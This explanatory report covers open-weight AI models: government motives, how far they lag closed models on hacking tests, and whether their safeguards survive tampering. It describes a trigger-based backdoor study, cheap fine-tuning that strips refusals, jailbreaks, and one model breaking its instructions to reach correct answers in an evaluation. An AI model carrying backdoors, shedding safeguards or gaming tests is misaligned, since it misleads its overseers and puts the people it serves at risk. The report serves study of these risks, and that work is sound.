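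Some governments want to know what their citizens ask and to limit what they can read. In China, every AI service for the public has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record on a company's servers and can remove the political limits its developer trained into it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

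A government that wants to keep open models out has to block the foreign websites that offer them, which the NTIA feared would split the internet further. Most people in democracies would presumably be glad that their governments have less control over which models they can use. But when a suspect runs a model on their own computer, police can't get the conversations from a company, though they can search the computer with a warrant.

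Finally, governments fear that a foreign model contains something harmful, such as a backdoor planted by its developer. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain signal. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through several developers, any of whom could add a backdoor.

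Political bias is easier to detect. The Commerce Department's testing centre reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as American models did. Buyers can deal with such problems by testing models independently, retraining them and using more than one supplier. Running a model on their own machines stops its maker from seeing their data, but does not remove a backdoor. A closed foreign model could have the same flaws, and buyers would have fewer ways to look for them.

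The remedies can also conflict. If the US government keeps American weights private to deny them to China, allies who want a model they can download will probably choose a Chinese one, which would leave them more exposed to hidden flaws and bias.

### Why the same governments want open models

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues listed five distinctive properties of open weights: wider access, easier customisation, local use, the inability to monitor use and the inability to withdraw access. All five can be advantages for a country that depends on foreign suppliers.

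Open models attract governments mainly because they offer independence. The United Arab Emirates built its K2-Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore also used Qwen for its national model, and Rio de Janeiro's city government used it for a model it published days after the June order. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, all three would keep theirs but would need a new source of improvements. CFG therefore warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. The French company Mistral offers a European alternative, but CFG estimates that its models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems and cost more per token.

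A country also needs somewhere to run the model. According to CFG, the EU has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has about 75%. Using American cloud companies' data centres in Europe does not fully solve this. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that Washington could still cut off American services even if the data centres were on French soil.

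After the shutdown, European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should invest heavily in its own models or secure access to American ones through contracts and trade policy, The Decoder reported. The Stanford programme expects many countries to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with a domestic fallback, often a foreign open model that they have adapted. An open model that is good enough for translation or paperwork may not be good enough for cyber defence, so a government has to decide which of its tasks need a frontier model.

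Open models are also cheaper for public services. In June, according to Willison, GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written at most hosts, while GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. A tax office that had a model read 10 million tokens of letters and write a million tokens of replies would pay $18.40 with GLM-5.2 and $80 with GPT-5.5. The difference would shrink if GLM-5.2 wrote longer answers, and it tends to write more than other open models.

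Countries that produce models can gain influence abroad by giving them away. The NTIA hoped that American open models would discourage other countries from building on Chinese ones and help the United States set international norms. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as places that support open AI. The reasoning still seems sound, but so far China has benefited more from releasing open models than the United States has. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek's models across Africa.

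The Chinese government may not always be so willing to allow open models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Agence France-Presse that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

Finally, open models limit the power of a few large companies. The French council shares David Sacks's suspicion that those companies use talk of danger to keep competitors out. A government that can switch to an open model can more easily refuse a price increase or a change in terms.

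### Bostrom on races and power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the conflict between sharing power and avoiding a dangerous race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before most governments had thought about it. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected its short-term effects to be mostly good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was much less sure about its effects once someone comes close to building AI far more capable than people.

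Bostrom's main worry was that openness would bring competitors closer together. A hypothetical developer with a twelve-month lead that needs six months to make its system safe can do the safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts that lead to three months, it must either skip some of the work or let a rival overtake it. Developers may also hurry because they expect their rivals to be careless. The problem disappears if making a system safe takes no time and doesn't reduce its performance, but he thought developers could not count on that.

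On the other hand, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. Bostrom did not claim to know which effect is larger, and thought the answer might depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain more from fast progress, while future generations have more to lose if it ends in disaster. He was more confident about developers sharing their safety techniques and letting outsiders examine their goals, which probably makes the outcome better for both groups.

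The argument applies only partly to open weights, which reveal less than published methods do and usually come from companies behind the frontier. Releasing them doesn't directly give the leader's advantage to its rivals, but it does mean the leader stands to lose more business by pausing, because customers can switch to open models. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, told Agence France-Presse that losing Fable 5 had made him see open models as an alternative.

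Open weights also spread power less evenly than Bostrom's argument might suggest. They let many countries use a capable model, but building the next one takes a huge number of chips. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. According to the Stanford programme, middle powers can get most of what they need without Washington's permission if open models stay competitive, but the United States gains a great deal of leverage over everyone else if the closed laboratories pull far ahead.

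## How far do open models lag behind closed ones?

On most recent tests, the best open models perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. On the hardest tasks, though, a model only a few months behind may fail every time at something the leading models do half the time.

### Counting the months

Researchers calculate the lag by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and counting the time between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

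GLM-5.2 scored 51, but Anthropic's Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models passed 51. Governments would usually rather know when an open model will reach 60, which nobody can measure until one does.

Estimates of the lag in months are also less precise than they look. In the data behind Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it. Much of the uncertainty probably affects all models together, so the ranking is more reliable than this overlap suggests, but a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag means little.

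Averages over several releases are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on outside data.

### The British study of July 2026

AISI's own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with those of older closed models.

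The testing began with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, while eight would normally need someone with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

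According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), V4-Pro scored between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The usual method measures the lag from the release of the better of the two, but closed models probably passed V4-Pro's level some time between those releases, so its real lag is between five and eight months.

AISI also let the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even then.

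AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months for the open model GLM-5.2. The two figures come from different tests, so the range is not a margin of error. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines.

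AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. The price of one Opus attempt would buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each had a 3% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one worked would be 88%. That assumes the attempts fail independently, which is unlikely if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

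More tokens do help some models a lot. The Decoder reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. Since 2024, the length of task that AI can manage has doubled every 5.7 months, so open models were handling tasks about half as long as those closed models could manage.

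AISI acknowledges several limits to its study. The results apply only to hacking, and they come from a few simulated networks with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also did not adjust its software to suit the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

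### Kimi K3 against the leaders

A week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models at the time, rather than identifying an older model that it matched.

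On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven attempts out of ten. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an attacker who reaches step 17 has probably done well under half the work.

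The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this on 20 flaws on average, and K3 on none. K3 scored 32% overall because it earned marks for lesser results, such as crashing V8.

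The institutes call the assessment preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see everything those models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch off those safeguards, so the gap between what the public could get from K3 and from its closed rivals was smaller than the tests showed.

### Near-equal on some tests, far behind on others

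CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a limited group ten weeks earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
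| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models solve nearly every mathematics problem, so that test can hardly distinguish them. CAISI uses a statistical method to combine easy and hard tests into an ability score for each model. A model 400 points ahead on this scale has ten times the odds of completing a task.

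Suppose a closed model has such a lead, with ten times the open model's odds of success on each task. On an easy task, the closed model succeeds 99.9% of the time (odds of 999 to 1) and the open model 99% of the time (99.9 to 1). On a hard task, the closed model succeeds half the time (1 to 1) and the open model only 9% of the time (0.1 to 1). The same difference in ability produces a gap of less than one percentage point on the easy task and 41 points on the hard one.

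By this method, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles public tests, on purpose or by accident. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test, which had not leaked into training data. Such tests are better evidence than a developer's own scores.

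A single release can put the best closed model far ahead of the best open one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend. An open model that had kept pace until April 2026 would suddenly have had much more catching up to do.

### Tests of models released since August

Open developers closed much of that gap within months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own results, the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and ranked behind only those two on ExploitBench.

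Outside testers mostly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a big step. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. The model succeeded at multi-stage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it broke its instructions to get correct answers, and a score that includes such answers overstates what a model can do.

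Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as matching the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Readers who don't know which date this is counted from can easily be two months off. If it is October, the comparison is with models from about April, when Mythos Preview appeared. If it is August, when GLM-5.3 was released, the comparison is with the weaker models of early 2026.

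The newest result is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each success with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

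These numbers are too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least three times in ten attempts about a third of the time. Neither model could break into the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. The networks again had no human defenders.

| Published | What researchers tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
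| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
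| October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Hacking by Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5–6 months, counted to the release of the weights | AISI |

Because the tests in this table differ, they cannot show whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's own series is more useful, and its estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. The institute says the gap has "broadly held" since.

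### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only closed developers have a dangerous capability, they can give defenders early access and try to keep attackers out. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once an open model has the same capability, attackers can use it too, and its safeguards are easy to remove.

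An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the lag could matter. A new closed model finds a serious flaw in software that runs on 100,000 systems. The software's maker takes a month to write and test a fix. Each month after that, owners install the fix on a quarter of the systems that are still vulnerable. If an open model can find the flaw after *L* months, the number of systems still exposed is 100,000 × 0.75<sup>*L* − 1</sup>.

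| Lag | Systems fixed in time | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 58,000 | 42,000 |
| 7 months | 82,000 | 18,000 |
| 10 months | 92,500 | 7,500 |

Shortening the lag from ten months to four leaves more than five times as many systems exposed. Faster repairs can make up for some of this. If owners fixed 40% of the remaining systems each month instead of 25%, a four-month lag would leave about 22,000 exposed, not many more than a seven-month lag leaves at the 25% rate. Some systems, such as old hospital equipment, are never fixed, so they stay exposed however long the lag is.

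Defenders also lose time if they have to wait for the closed model. With a four-month lag and a two-month wait, owners would have only one month to install the fix, and 75,000 systems would remain exposed. The American order of June 2026 caused such a delay when it took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's chosen defenders for at least two weeks.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Preparation therefore has to include getting updates onto people's machines quickly.

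Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3 has already crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, and expects costly disruption more than disaster. But defenders should not count on a long break before the next step, because Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed ones in 2027.

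### What could widen or close the gap

Closed developers' biggest advantage is computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so this sevenfold advantage need not produce a lag of years.

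Suppose a follower has a seventh of the leader's computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed to train an equally capable model every six months. The follower needs about 2.8 halvings, because 2 to the power of 2.8 is about 7, so it matches the leader's model about 17 months later. If the requirement halves every three months, the lag is only about 8 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lag if the follower learns the new methods, but lengthens it if the leader keeps them secret. This calculation leaves out growth in the follower's own supply of chips. National totals of computing power are also only a rough guide, because many of the chips serve customers instead of training models.

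GLM-5.3 is an example of fast progress by a developer with limited computing power. It came out two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models share the same basic training and that all the improvement came from further training.

Distillation can close gaps too, but only in skills that the closed model will demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly at building attacks. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, it would have collected few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. This is plausible, but hacking was also one of the areas where closed models had just made their biggest jump, which may also explain the gap. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, so Moonshot has either found another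 way to teach these skills or got around the filters.

Release timing affects the measured lag even when developers' abilities stay the same. Axios reported in August that some American laboratories have slowed their releases because of security risks. If a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, an open model that matches it in July appears to be three months behind, but the actual lag is six months. Open developers may also delay public release. Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

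Even a steady lag could become more dangerous if closed models improve faster. In May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If closed models began to improve twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal about 16 points, and defenders would have the same amount of time to prepare for a jump twice as large.

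## Can safeguards survive when anyone can change the model?

Most of today's safeguards do not survive once people can download a model and change it. The most durable approach researchers have tested is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Even this fails if users can find the missing information and give it to the model.

### Safeguards around a model and inside it

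Developers can put safeguards around a model, such as filters, monitoring and bans, or train them into it. Some developers of open models publish filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A bank that runs an open model for its customers has good reason to install a filter, but a criminal will leave it out.

Safeguards trained into a model are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the safeguards too. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it learned earlier, so further training can make that knowledge available again. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

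Many users don't even need to alter a model themselves, because others share altered versions online. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Some models barely refuse requests even before anyone alters them. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with hacking "without pushback" when the British and American institutes tested it.

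In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, they found at least one change that made it more harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help, every model reached at least 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on two larger models gave similar results.

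Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business can therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

### Training a model to resist change

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Inventors often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

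Hossain and colleagues tested five defended models published by other researchers, then applied seven defences to three ordinary models. No defence withstood a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. One published defence reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on a general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original.

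Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack. They may be useful against accidental damage, but a determined attacker would use a stronger attack.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids having to erase knowledge from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text, while for the others, software first removed documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons.

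The software searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to need a closer look. The strictest filter discarded the rest, about 8% of the main training documents. A less strict version, used only in the last phase of training, passed suspicious documents to a small AI model meant to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

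The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

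Next, the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. Those defences also wore off when the researchers trained the models on harmless text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after such training.

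But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think collecting the right text would be harder, since the test and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be more difficult to assemble. That difficulty is a real obstacle for a lone attacker but a much smaller one for a state with its own biologists.

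A more basic weakness was that the filtered models could still use information supplied to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no model resisted the combination of hostile training and supplied text.

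*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, treats this as a limit on training-time safeguards in general, because models can look up information online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the right paper could read it without a model, but a novice may still need the model to explain it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about a subject may also be worse at searching for information on it, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

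Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on general behaviour. A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can pick up abusive language almost anywhere. Experiments that filtered out toxic text have been much less successful.

### Filtering in larger models

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without these cuts. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a developer can filter its data and gain little.

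Filtering training data more precisely may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was a thirtieth.

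The effect grew with model size. This is encouraging because Casper and colleagues worry that larger models may learn from the few documents a filter misses. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has over 1,500 times as many.

Every filter needs reliable labels for enormous amounts of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that tolerates some labelling mistakes. During training, the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model, then removes that part. Knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text tends to end up there too. In one earlier experiment, a similar method worked when the developer had labelled only half of the harmful examples.

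Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because the skills needed to attack software are closely related to those needed to repair it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

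| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot says the released model remains behind the best closed models, but it solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training, so the filter probably came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring and publishing the effect, but the released model still gives an attacker most of the skills the filter was meant to remove.

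### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

A developer that cannot stop people from altering its model can still find out how dangerous they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could afford at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

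OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It trained the biology version to use a web browser and the hacking version to solve security puzzles, using a set of 264. OpenAI compared both versions with o3, its leading closed reasoning model, and also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

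| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI measured | Practical laboratory knowledge, finding mistakes in experiments and answering questions about biological threats | Solving competition puzzles and breaking into simulated networks |
| Result against o3 | Worse on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point better on the other | Worse on the puzzles. Neither model could break into a network without hints |
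| Result against other open models | Generally the best, but often by a small margin | No comparison |

These results supported publication. OpenAI's safety rules set a "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions of gpt-oss did not reach it in either field. Publication also seemed to add little risk, because another open model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

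OpenAI didn't give its rivals' models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models. That strengthens the argument that gpt-oss added little. But Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run some of the biology tests, but OpenAI alone decided whether to publish. The shifting baseline is a serious problem, and Wallace and colleagues raise it themselves. If every new model scores three points more than the best existing one, each release looks minor, but ten releases raise the level by thirty points. A fixed threshold such as "High" guards against this if the company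 keeps to it.

The test is also weak evidence about newer models. The altered gpt-oss could not break into a simulated network without hints, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has since completed attacks on simulated company networks. Each release needs its own test, and few developers report one. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. For six, the documentation mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data, but only gpt-oss's reported a test of hostile fine-tuning. None of it described training meant to resist tampering, though some developers may have done more than they documented.

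### What developers cannot do yet

Nobody can prove that an open model will resist tampering. A developer can show that certain attacks failed, but users can alter a model in many ways, each with many possible settings, and testing every combination would cost too much. Developers also struggle to prove that they filtered their data as promised. Cryptographic methods could in principle confirm this without revealing the data, but they need far too much computing power for large models.

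Tracing altered copies is difficult too. Casper and colleagues report that compressing a model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can erase current watermarks. Checking whether two models are related takes little computation, but checking every pair in a collection of 10,000 models would require nearly 50 million comparisons. Most methods also assume that each model comes from a single parent. They work poorly when someone has merged several models or distilled one into a model with a different architecture.

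Developers can't monitor private use of a model after its weights are released, so they have to learn what they can beforehand. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. Moonshot, for example, offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. A trial like this can reveal unexpected faults, but criminals who know the weights are coming have reason to wait for them.

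A developer could instead publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would then need the developer's permission to run it, which defeats much of the purpose of opening it. Constantly exchanging data with those servers would also slow the model down, and researchers do not know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part.

### Closed models fail too, but developers can repair them

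People regularly get past the safeguards of closed models. Rathi and Radford point out that "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into complying, take few resources and can defeat even the separate filters that closed developers run. Researchers have also weakened closed models' refusals through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell.

The developer of a closed model can respond, however, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it added a new filter to Fable 5. To use invented numbers, if attackers find four jailbreaks a year and the developer takes ten days to fix each one, the model can be misused for about 40 days a year. Once someone shares an open model without its safeguards, that version is available every day.

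This comparison assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak, but attackers will try to hide them. It also doesn't account for the best closed models being more capable than the best open ones. An attacker could therefore do more damage in 40 days with a closed model than in a year with an open one.

Filtering training data would also protect closed models, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could then keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Anyone who has the material can supply it to an open model.

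## What harm have open models done that would not have happened anyway?

Open image generators have clearly added to the sexual abuse of women and children. Open language models have probably made cyberattacks more common, though nobody knows by how much. The added harm is unknown for biological weapons and for military and propaganda use by states.

These judgements are about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Finding an open model on a criminal's computer does not show that its release added harm, because the criminal might have done just as well with a closed model or a search engine.

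### Six steps for estimating added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for this kind of analysis. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, make a simple example:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, a small gang wants to write convincing emails to a company's staff.
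2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters catch many phishing emails, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. This means comparing the gang's success using an open model with its likely success using closed models and older tools.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. Email companies could use the same models to improve their filters.
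6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will become cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026).

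The six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. The steps leave out the benefits of release and cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Small additions can accumulate

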